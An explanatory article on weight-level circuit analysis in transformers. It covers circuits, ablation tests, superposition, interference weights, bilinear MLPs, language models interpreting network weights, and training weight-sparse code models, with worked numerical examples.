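# Weight-level circuit analysis in sparse transformer models for code

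## Circuits, weights and activations in a transformer

Circuit analysis is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. A circuit is the small part of a network that carries out one behaviour, such as closing a string of text with the right kind of quotation mark. Researchers look for circuits by recording the values that pass through the network while it runs, or by reading the weights, the fixed numbers used to compute those values. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) developed the approach on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended it to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers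 have interpretable circuits* (2025), forcing most of the weights to zero so that people could follow the remaining connections one by one.

### From a line of Python to a prediction

Before a model processes a line of code such as `print("hello")`, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list. In the Python models of Gao and colleagues, an opening bracket and the quote after it form a single token, so the line might become `print`, `("`, `hello` and `")`. The model's task is to predict each token from the ones before it, such as `")` from the first three.

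A transformer first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each coordinate of this vector is a residual channel. Small models have hundreds of channels and large ones tens of thousands, but this invented example uses three. Channel 1 is 1 on an opening quote and 0 on other tokens. Channel 2 is +1 on a double quote, −1 on a single quote and 0 on other tokens. Channel 3 starts at 0 everywhere. The token `("` therefore starts as (1, 1, 0), `('` as (1, −1, 0), and both `print` and `hello` as (0, 0, 0).

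Next comes an attention layer, which moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head goes through the same steps:

1. At the current position the head multiplies the residual vector by a weight matrix to get a query. At that position and every earlier one it computes a key and a value in the same way, with two other matrices.
2. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for each position. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
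3. The head averages the values, weighting each by its share.
4. It multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

In the example, the key is 4 times channel 1, the query is always 1, the value is channel 2, and the output goes to channel 3 with a weight of 1. At `hello`, the scores are 0 for `print`, 4 for `("` and 0 for `hello`. Softmax turns them into shares of about 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, so the head adds 0.96 to channel 3. This makes the type of the opening quote available at the position where the model makes its prediction.

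An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer follows and processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual channels and passes it through a nonlinear function to produce the neuron's activation. A simple choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Suppose one neuron reads channel 3 with a weight of 2 and writes back to channel 3 with a weight of 1. Its activation is 1.93, and channel 3 rises to 2.89.

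Finally, the unembedding matrix turns the residual vector into a score, or logit, for every token on the list. In this example, the logit of `")` is the value of channel 3, the logit of `')` is minus that value, and all other tokens are left out. The logits are 2.89 and −2.89, and softmax gives `")` a probability of 0.997. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct token's probability. The correct token here is `")`, so the loss is 0.003. An even guess between the two tokens would give a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a large body of text.

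When the input is `print('hello`, the head adds −0.96 to channel 3. The neuron's weighted sum is negative, so its activation is zero and it adds nothing. The model still assigns the correct `')` a probability of 0.87, which gives a loss of 0.14.

### Weights and activations

The residual values, attention shares and neuron outputs in these two runs are activations, which change with the input. The 4, the 2 and the 1s are weights. Training set their values, which are the same for every input.

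Suppose neuron A is active inside comments, neuron B, in a later layer, raises the logit of a closing bracket, and the weight from A to B is −3. A researcher who records both neurons on code without comments finds A at zero throughout and learns nothing about the connection. The weight shows that, on any text, an activation of 1 in A lowers B's input by 3. Recordings can also suggest connections that do not exist. If two neurons rise together on a thousand prompts, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. A weight of zero between the two would rule out a direct connection. However, the weight alone does not show how often A is active, what it responds to, or whether B's other inputs usually outweigh its effect.

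In a transformer, the connection between A and B runs through the residual stream. To calculate its strength, we multiply A's output weight to each channel by B's input weight from that channel, then add up the products. If A writes to a single channel with a weight of −1.5 and B reads that channel with a weight of 2, the connection has a strength of −3. Elhage and colleagues call such a product a virtual weight. In a dense model, almost every weight is nonzero, so the sum includes every channel.

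The best early evidence that people can interpret weights came from InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues studied neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, including the 5-by-5 grids of weights that connect simple curve detectors to more complex ones in the next layer. When two connected detectors had similar orientations, the positive weights lay along the curve, and when their orientations were opposed, the weights along the curve were inhibitory. The researchers then set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They also found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

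### Circuits and how to test them

*Zoom In* defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network. Its nodes are neurons or directions (weighted combinations of neurons in one layer), and its edges are the weights between nodes in adjacent layers. In a transformer, edges can skip layers because what each layer adds to the residual stream is available to all later layers.

Researchers disagree about how large a node should be. Li and Subramani compared two options in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), using models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Counting whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes gave between 234 and 1,188 nodes per model, while counting individual MLP neurons gave between 229,376 and 350,208. Gao and colleagues define nodes more finely, as single neurons, single attention channels (one coordinate of a query, key or value), and single reads or writes of a residual channel.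 Each nonzero weight is an edge. By this definition, the neuron in the quote example forms the simplest possible MLP circuit, with three nodes (the read of channel 3, the neuron, and the write to channel 3) and two edges (the weights 2 and 1).

The standard test of a proposed circuit is ablation, which overwrites an activation to find out whether it matters. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts. The two can give different results. For example, a neuron whose activation is 5 on every input carries no information, but setting it to zero shifts everything downstream and may break the model, whereas mean ablation leaves it at 5. A third option, activation patching, inserts the activation from a different prompt.

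A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the researcher ablates everything outside it, and necessary if the behaviour fails when the researcher ablates only the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the sufficiency test as F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)) for every a not in C, which means running model M on input x while forcing each activation a outside circuit C to a replacement value ã. The paper argues that a circuit's score is sensitive to how the researcher carries out the ablation.

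In the quote example, the attention head is necessary because setting its output to zero leaves channel 3 at 0, and the model then cannot determine which quote is correct. Without the MLP neuron, the probability of the correct double quote falls from 0.997 to 0.87, so whether the neuron belongs to the circuit depends on how low a loss the researcher requires.

Patching components one at a time can identify different sets of components as necessary and as sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a model that recognises the phrase "Nobel Peace", in which an attention head passes on "Nobel" and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Corrupting the head, the neuron or the word embeddings breaks the behaviour, so each is necessary. But in a run on a corrupted prompt, restoring the neuron's activation alone brings the behaviour back.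 A researcher who only tried restoring single components would therefore find the neuron but miss the head and embeddings it depends on.

A circuit can also pass a necessity test without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five dense models. They defined a circuit's necessity as the extra accuracy lost by ablating it instead of a random set of nodes of the same size and composition, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy. Most circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were necessary, but ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only slightly more than ablating other tasks' circuits, by 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 points with another. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks but much less stable across examples. With the first method, the nodes shared by at least half of a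 task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the nodes were heads and blocks, and 3.9% when they were neurons.

Short pieces of Python suit this kind of testing because the strict syntax can leave only one correct next token. A string that opens with a double quote, for example, must close with one. The loss on that token then measures how well the model performs the behaviour. In English, dozens of words could follow "The committee decided to", with no single correct choice. Researchers can also write prompts in pairs, such as `print("hello` and `print('hello`, which differ in one token and require different answers. Any difference between the model's two outputs must then originate at the token that differs. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each pose a choice between two completions. Swapping activations within a pair can miss relevant nodes, however.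 In one task the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts use the same variable name. Swapping leaves the nodes that carry the name unchanged, so they appear irrelevant. Mean ablation avoids this problem, and Gao and colleagues found that it gave more complete circuits.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A weight can be interpreted only if the nodes at both ends have a meaning. A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues explain that such neurons are a problem for circuit analysis because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately. In language models, neurons with a clear meaning at first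 seemed rare. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of their neuron's variance.

One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons or channels by using overlapping patterns. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studied this in very small networks. Suppose a network with two channels has to store the three concepts "in a string", "in a list" and "in a comment". It can give them directions that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle: string (1, 0), list (−0.5, 0.87) and comment (−0.5, −0.87). To store a concept, the network adds its direction to the channels. To read a concept back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that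 concept's direction and applies a ReLU.

| Concepts present | Stored vector | Dot products (string, list, comment) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| String and list | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A concept that occurs alone comes back perfectly, two that occur together come back at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only when concepts rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues found results consistent with this when they trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept only the most important ones and gave each its own dimension. As the features became rarer, the networks fit more of them into the same dimensions. Networks without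 the ReLU never did this.

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, because when there are more concepts than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one concept. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two neurons store two concepts as the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are perpendicular, so the concepts do not interfere.

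Researchers dispute how much superposition real networks contain. In October 2026 Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread the classic evidence, including the cat and car neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, the new reading is that the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. *Zoom In* had rejected such a shared feature because images optimised to excite the neuron contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons in language models write to the residual stream rather than what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once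 in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Where superposition occurs, it makes a dense weight matrix hard to interpret. Suppose the next layer stores the same three concepts in the same triangle, and the only connection needed is from "string" in the first layer to "string" in the second. A 2-by-2 matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere provides it, but also connects every other pair of concepts, with a strength equal to the product of their first coordinates. "String" connects to "string" with strength 1, but there are also eight unwanted connections, four with strength −0.5 and four with strength 0.25. A matrix of four numbers cannot set nine connections independently, and in a full-sized dense matrix each entry contributes to a great many connections. Gao and colleagues force most weights to zero for this reason. A neuron that can read from and write to only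 a few channels has much less room to spread a concept across many of them.

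## Reading circuits from the weights of dense and bilinear models

Individual entries in a dense model's weight matrices are rarely interpretable, but products of several matrices can be easier to interpret. If a product maps input tokens to output tokens, each row and column corresponds to a token, and a person can look up what the model does with that token.

### Attention heads as tables of tokens

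Elhage and colleagues worked this out for small transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers. Let E be the embedding matrix and U the unembedding matrix, and let Q, K, V and O be the matrices that one head uses to compute queries, keys, values and outputs. Write each token as a vector with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere, so that token a has the residual vector Ea. Leaving aside token positions and normalisation, a head in the first layer does two things:

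- **It scores earlier tokens.** The current token b has the query QEb, and an earlier token a has the key KEa. Their dot product is bᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)a.
- **It changes the logits.** Token a has the value VEa. The head multiplies this by O, and the unembedding turns the result into logits, so token a contributes (UOVE)a, scaled by its share of the attention.

The two matrices in brackets have one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key matrix, EᵀQᵀKE, gives the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. The output-value matrix, UOVE, gives the change in every next-token logit from attending to a token. In a one-layer model, the only other contribution to the logits is UE, the direct path from the current token to the prediction. It can only encode which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

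Take an invented model with a vocabulary of three tokens, `x`, `y` and `=`, and three residual channels. Channel 1 is 1 on variable names, channel 2 is +1 on `x` and −1 on `y`, and channel 3 is 1 on `=`. The embeddings are therefore (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The head's query is 4 times channel 3, its key is channel 1, and its value is channel 2, which it writes back to channel 2. The logit of `x` is channel 2, the logit of `y` is minus channel 2, and the logit of `=` is always 0. Multiplying the matrices gives these attention scores:

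| Current token | Score for an earlier `x` | Score for an earlier `y` | Score for `=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `y` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `=` | 4 | 4 | 0 |

They also give these effects on the logits:

| Token attended to | Logit of `x` | Logit of `y` | Logit of `=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| `y` | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| `=` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tables alone show that after an equals sign, this head attends to a variable name and makes the same name more likely to come next, as in `x = x + 1`. Running the model on the input `x =` confirms this. The attention shares are 0.98 for `x` and 0.02 for `=`, so the head adds 0.98 to the logit of `x` and subtracts 0.98 from the logit of `y`. This raises the probability of `x` from one third to 0.66.

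Elhage and colleagues found that copying of this kind is very common in trained models, and they used the eigenvalues of the output-value matrix to detect it automatically. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means a group of tokens raises its own logits. In the example, the combination "`x` minus `y`" has an eigenvalue of 2, and the other two eigenvalues are 0. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in a one-layer model 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. The test is not conclusive, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

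The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. A head that promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The query-key matrix links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the output-value matrix links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither matrix links all three words at once. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, each table has 2.5 billion entries. An entry can also be misleading on its own. A head may have a weight of zero for some token only because another head already has the same effect, and attention scores for different current tokens are not on a common scale. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but there are too many numbers to keep in mind.

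A second attention layer adds paths that pass through two heads, and its queries and keys can include what the first layer wrote. For example, in a text of the form "A B … A", a head in the first layer can record at B that the previous token was A. At the second A, a head in the second layer can then attend to B, because it follows an A, and copy it. Elhage and colleagues call this second head an induction head, and found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP layers, where the nonlinearity prevents them from multiplying the matrices together.

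### Virtual weights between distant layers

Virtual weights, the products that gave the connection of −3 in the earlier example, also connect distant layers. For example, multiplying the output matrix of layer 3 by the input matrix of layer 20 gives the direct connections between them. The same calculation can suggest what a single neuron does. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights. Such a neuron reads a pattern and writes its negative, which may erase information that is no longer needed.

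A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has channels. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons as channels have written to the stream. Virtual weights between neurons therefore mix many signals, and the neurons may also be polysemantic. Many researchers now use transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's outputs from its inputs. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream through an encoder vector and writes back to it through a decoder vector.

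Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, give the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token, following a formula by Dunefsky and colleagues, as:

contribution = (activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

Suppose the earlier feature's decoder vector is (0.5, −1, 0) and the later feature's encoder vector is (2, −1, 3). Their dot product, the virtual weight, is 2. If the earlier feature has an activation of 3, it adds 6 to the later feature's input. The activation varies with the text, but the virtual weight does not. The formula covers the direct path through the residual stream, while paths through attention heads also depend on where the heads attend. The encoder and decoder vectors belong to the transcoder, not the original model, and training them requires a large sample of the model's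 activations.

### Interference weights

Even when the features are good, the connections between them can be hard to read because superposition creates unwanted virtual weights, some of which can be large. The earlier triangle of three concepts had eight. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these unwanted weights interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and argue that they may be the main obstacle to explaining a whole model from its weights.

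In one experiment, a small network was trained to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Each feature should connect only to itself, so every other connection is interference. When a second network was trained from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Most useful weights in this simple case are also larger than the interference weights, so a reader could ignore the small ones. A further experiment, meant to be closer to real language models, trained networks to imitate a more complicated set of connections between 128 features, using 16 dimensions. In these networks, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size.

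Olah, Turner and Conerly consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the weight a model has and the weight it would have with enough room for every feature. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it does not increase the model's loss. Both take a lot of computation to apply, since tens of millions of features have hundreds of trillions of possible connections. The researchers describe their results as very preliminary and are unsure whether safety researchers can ignore interference weights, which do affect the model's output. These weights may also be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

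Researchers at Anthropic proposed a cheaper filter called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). It multiplies the virtual weight from feature i to feature j by a measure of how active i is when j is active:

TWERA = (virtual weight) × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two activations, and E is the average over a large body of text. Suppose a feature for Python comments has a virtual weight of 5 to a feature for French verbs, but the two are never active on the same token. The average of aᵢaⱼ is then 0, and so is the TWERA. A feature for French nouns with a virtual weight of only 1 to the same verb feature has a TWERA of 2 if its activation averages 2 where the verb feature is active.

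This correction makes the analysis depend on data again, which reading weights was supposed to avoid. A different dataset gives different averages and can change which connections look important. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that TWERA values often differ greatly from the underlying weights. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one neuron's connection of −3 always keeps another neuron switched off, the two are never active together, so TWERA gives the connection a score of zero despite its effect.

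Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found clear examples of interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They fitted a transcoder to its MLP layer and calculated every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. In one example, the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN", but the largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to the logits supports "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The model still predicts "E" because the contributions from other paths outweigh it.

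Using about 537 million tokens of text, Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's output. For a sample of weights, they also estimated helpfulness, meaning how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place. Size alone was sometimes a good guide, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights were helpful and went to the byte tokens that begin Chinese characters. But a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens.

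Some weights are misleading for reasons other than overlap. One feature in the same model is active on line breaks in repeated code declarations. It depends on attention to nearby code, and negative weights stop it from responding to other whitespace. Its largest positive inputs come from token positions, which suggests that it tracks position, but the attention layer supplies an almost exactly opposite position signal that roughly cancels them.

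Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Either cut still leaves tens of millions of weights for a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 8 million virtual weights (2.43%), nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that filtering out interference is not enough, and that a sparse description would need a better set of features.

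### Labelling features from their weights

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting texts that activate it and asking a language model what they have in common. Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed a method called WeightLens that uses the weights instead. It starts with the earliest layer and labels each transcoder feature in three steps:

1. It multiplies the embedding matrix by the feature's encoder vector, which shows how strongly each token would activate the feature directly. Tokens with exceptionally high scores become candidates for the label. The cutoff is 4 standard deviations for GPT-2 Small and 4.5 for two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
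2. It calculates the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers. If a connection is more than 3 standard deviations from the average, the earlier feature's label supplies further candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token by itself and discards any that do not activate the feature. The remaining tokens, reduced to their dictionary forms, become the label. The method can also add tokens that the feature makes more likely in the output.

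The second step matters because many features get their input indirectly. In Gemma, a layer 20 feature activates on the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. The useful connection comes from a layer 18 feature that responds directly to "all", "All" and "ALL".

WeightLens found labels for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. The rest mostly respond to a token only in certain contexts, so no list of single tokens describes them. In Gemma and Llama these features are most common in the middle layers. Labels based on activations were also poor for the features that WeightLens did not label.

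The researchers compared the labels on about 250 features per layer, with a language model as the judge. WeightLens generally did as well as or better than activation-based methods on two measures: whether texts written to match the label activated the feature, and whether the feature was more active on matching texts than on random ones. It did worse on purity, which is how exclusively the feature is active on texts that match its label. For example, one feature in layer 3 of Gemma is active on the token "receptor", which WeightLens finds, and on Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib, which WeightLens misses. An earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to this one, but those words alone do not activate it, so the third step discards them.

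WeightLens therefore does not need a large collection of texts at the labelling stage, but it still has to run the model to tell useful connections from noise.

### Bilinear MLPs

Another option is to change the architecture so that the weights are easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this by removing the nonlinear function from the MLP layer. In an ordinary MLP, a neuron's ReLU switches on or off depending on all its inputs together, so no fixed table can show what one input contributes. A bilinear neuron multiplies two weighted sums instead. For an input vector x and two weight matrices A and B, the neurons' activations are

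g(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Bx)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. As in an ordinary MLP, an output matrix then writes the result to the residual stream.

If neuron k uses the rows aₖ and bₖ of the two matrices, its activation is (aₖ·x)(bₖ·x), which is a weighted sum of products of two inputs. These weights form a three-dimensional table, or third-order tensor, with the entry aₖᵢbₖⱼ for neuron k and inputs i and j. To study one output direction, such as the logit of a particular token, we add up the neurons' slices of this table, each weighted by how strongly the neuron contributes to that direction. The result is a matrix M, and the output in that direction is exactly xᵀMx.

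Since xᵢxⱼ is the same as xⱼxᵢ, we can make M symmetric without changing the output. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … and perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, so the output becomes

xᵀMx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each term depends on only one direction in the input, and the terms with the largest eigenvalues usually matter most.

For a two-dimensional example, let x₁ be 1 if the text contains a negation such as "not", and let x₂ be 1 if the model is inclined to predict a negative word such as "bad". One neuron has a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), so its activation is x₁x₂, and it raises the logit of "good" by that amount. The symmetric matrix M has zeros on the diagonal and ½ off it. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so the output x₁x₂ equals (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4.

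| Input | Positive term | Negative term | Effect on "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation only | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Negative word only | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Pearce and colleagues found a similar circuit in a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple children's stories. One of its features raises the logits of words such as "good" and "safe" when a negation occurs together with features that favour negative words. The feature's matrix has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). A prediction from these two terms alone had a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's activation on inputs where it was active. They chose this circuit as a clear example, but most features they tested in three language models also had a correlation above 0.75 with a prediction from just two eigenvectors.

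The method worked especially well on small image classifiers. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the main eigenvectors for the digit 5 picked out its top stroke and its bottom curve. Networks trained from different random starts had similar main eigenvectors, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Overfitting was also visible in the eigenvectors, some of which concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. The researchers used only the weights to build patterns that made the network misread digits when added to an image.

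Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers reached the same loss as standard layers with equal training time, and a slightly higher loss with equal data. But the method only applies to models built with bilinear layers, and it analyses one layer at a time. It also needs a meaningful output direction to start from. In a shallow network this can be the logit of a class, but in the language models the researchers took their directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into sparse features, so these directions depend on data. An eigenvector also may not have a single meaning, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular to one another and the concepts a model uses may not be.

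Tracr, a compiler from DeepMind, turns a human-written program into transformer weights, so researchers know the compiled model's correct circuit in advance.

### Language models as readers of weights

In 2026 Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could work out what small neural networks do by reading their weights as text. In November 2026 two researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on similar tasks. They found that it could identify structure in the weights but often guessed when asked what the network had learned from.

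In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three small language models, one on Python code, one on romanized Japanese, and one on English. Claude received only the middle layers, without the embedding or unembedding, and could analyse the weights in a Python session. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the head that Kundu had measured as copying, but it also named English as the training language, although only one of the three models had learned from English. In the original study, which used different networks, GPT-6 Astra named the right language in all six attempts, so Claude's failure does not show that the information is missing from the weights.

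Other tests by Kundu gave mixed results. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, and it named the correct Atari game from a game-playing network's weights in 14 of 20 attempts. With networks trained on simple control tasks, it named the well-known benchmark that matched the number of inputs and outputs in 47 of 56 runs, but the input and output counts alone can suggest an answer.

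Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this kind of guessing directly by giving Claude all the weights of small image classifiers, without tools or any way to run them. Some had been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset with ten classes in a fixed order, four of them vehicles and six animals. Claude correctly named CIFAR-10 and noticed that the output weights separate classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the others, which is the division between vehicles and animals.

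Ahmed then rearranged the outputs so that the vehicles were in positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude again found the correct grouping, but it named the classes in the standard order and got every name wrong. For example, it labeled output 2 as birds when that output now stood for airplanes. It also said that three networks trained on pictures of fast food had been trained on CIFAR-10, and it mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos. Most of these tests were single runs with one model. Even so, the result with the rearranged network shows that Claude found the grouping in the weights and took the names from what it already knew about CIFAR-10.

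## Training a code model in which most weights are zero

Filtering virtual weights and switching to bilinear layers both leave most of a model's weights nonzero. Gao and colleagues instead trained a transformer similar to GPT-2 and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the goal as a network with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections.

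### Why fewer connections should be easier to read

A limit on nonzero weights penalizes spreading a concept over many channels. Suppose one neuron detects that the code is inside a string, and five later neurons need this information. If the first neuron writes to a single residual channel, the network needs one weight to write the information and five to read it. If the neuron writes a pattern across ten channels, the network needs 10 weights to write it and 50 to read it. A dense model has all these weights anyway, so the pattern requires no extra weights and may leave room for more concepts. In a weight-sparse model, the pattern uses 54 more nonzero weights than the single channel does, and those weights could have lowered the loss elsewhere.

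The limit discourages spreading but does not rule it out, since a neuron with 20 inputs can still respond to two unrelated things. It does restrict the connections. A short post by one of the researchers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, defines circuit sparsity as most features having no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity ensures this if we treat the neurons and residual channels themselves as the features, whereas activation sparsity does not, because rarely active features can still connect to thousands of others.

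Researchers can also get sparse connections in other ways, such as training sparse autoencoders so that each feature in one layer depends on few features in the layer before. According to the post, weight sparsity is a straightforward way to be sure there are no interference weights, but researchers have to train a new model, at what the post calls "a terrible cost".

### One training step

The network starts out dense. Each training step then has three parts:

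1. The model predicts the next tokens in a batch of code, and backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss for every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. The optimizer, AdamW, updates every weight.
3. In each matrix, the algorithm keeps a set number of entries with the largest absolute values and changes the rest to zero.

AdamW stores two running averages for each weight, called moments: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. With learning rate η, it changes a weight w to

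w − η × (m / (√v + ε) + λw)

The term λw is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero. Gao and colleagues set both λ and ε to 0.1. Most training runs use a tiny ε, such as 10⁻⁸, so that even weights with very small gradients get full-sized updates. With ε at 0.1, a weight whose gradients are much smaller than 0.1 gets a much smaller update.

Here is one step on an invented matrix with three neurons, four input channels and a limit of four nonzero weights. The updates are larger than they would be in practice.

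| Neuron | Weights before the step | After AdamW | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0, 0, −0.40 | 0.88, 0.05, 0.01, −0.37 | 0.88, 0, 0, −0.37 |
| B | 0, 0.70, 0, 0 | 0.10, 0.74, −0.03, 0.02 | 0, 0.74, 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, −0.20, 0 | −0.25, 0.01, −0.15, −0.06 | −0.25, 0, 0, 0 |

AdamW makes all twelve entries nonzero, and the algorithm keeps only 0.88, 0.74, −0.37 and −0.25. Neuron C now reads channel 1 instead of channel 3. The limit on nonzero entries applies to the whole matrix, so neuron A can have two inputs while the others have one each.

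The algorithm resets the remaining entries to zero after every step, so a zero weight can only come back if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight that would otherwise stay. The moments help because AdamW still averages the gradients of zero weights, so a weight whose gradient has the same sign for many steps builds up a larger update than one whose gradient keeps changing sign.

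The researchers also tried an older method by Louizos and colleagues, which replaces the count of nonzero weights with a smooth approximation and adds it to the loss as a penalty. At high sparsity the model often switched off all its weights and stopped learning, so they set a minimum value for the penalty. Even with this change, the method had a slightly higher loss than keeping only the largest weights at every level of sparsity on a small language-modelling test.

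### Removing weights gradually

At the start of training the weights are random, so the largest ones are not yet the most useful. Gao and colleagues therefore lower L0 linearly from fully dense to its target over the first half of training. For their largest and sparsest models, they extend this to the first 80%.

The researchers found that models with fewer nonzero weights need a higher learning rate, so they multiply the usual schedule by 1/√L0, where L0 is the fraction of weights that are nonzero. If the target is 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, this factor grows about 32-fold, with nearly all of the growth late in the reduction. Halfway through, about half the weights are left and the factor is only 1.4. When a tenth are left, it is 3.2. The learning rate therefore climbs to a sharp peak, and they call the schedule a "sharkfin". Without the extra factor, lowering L0 gradually had no benefit.

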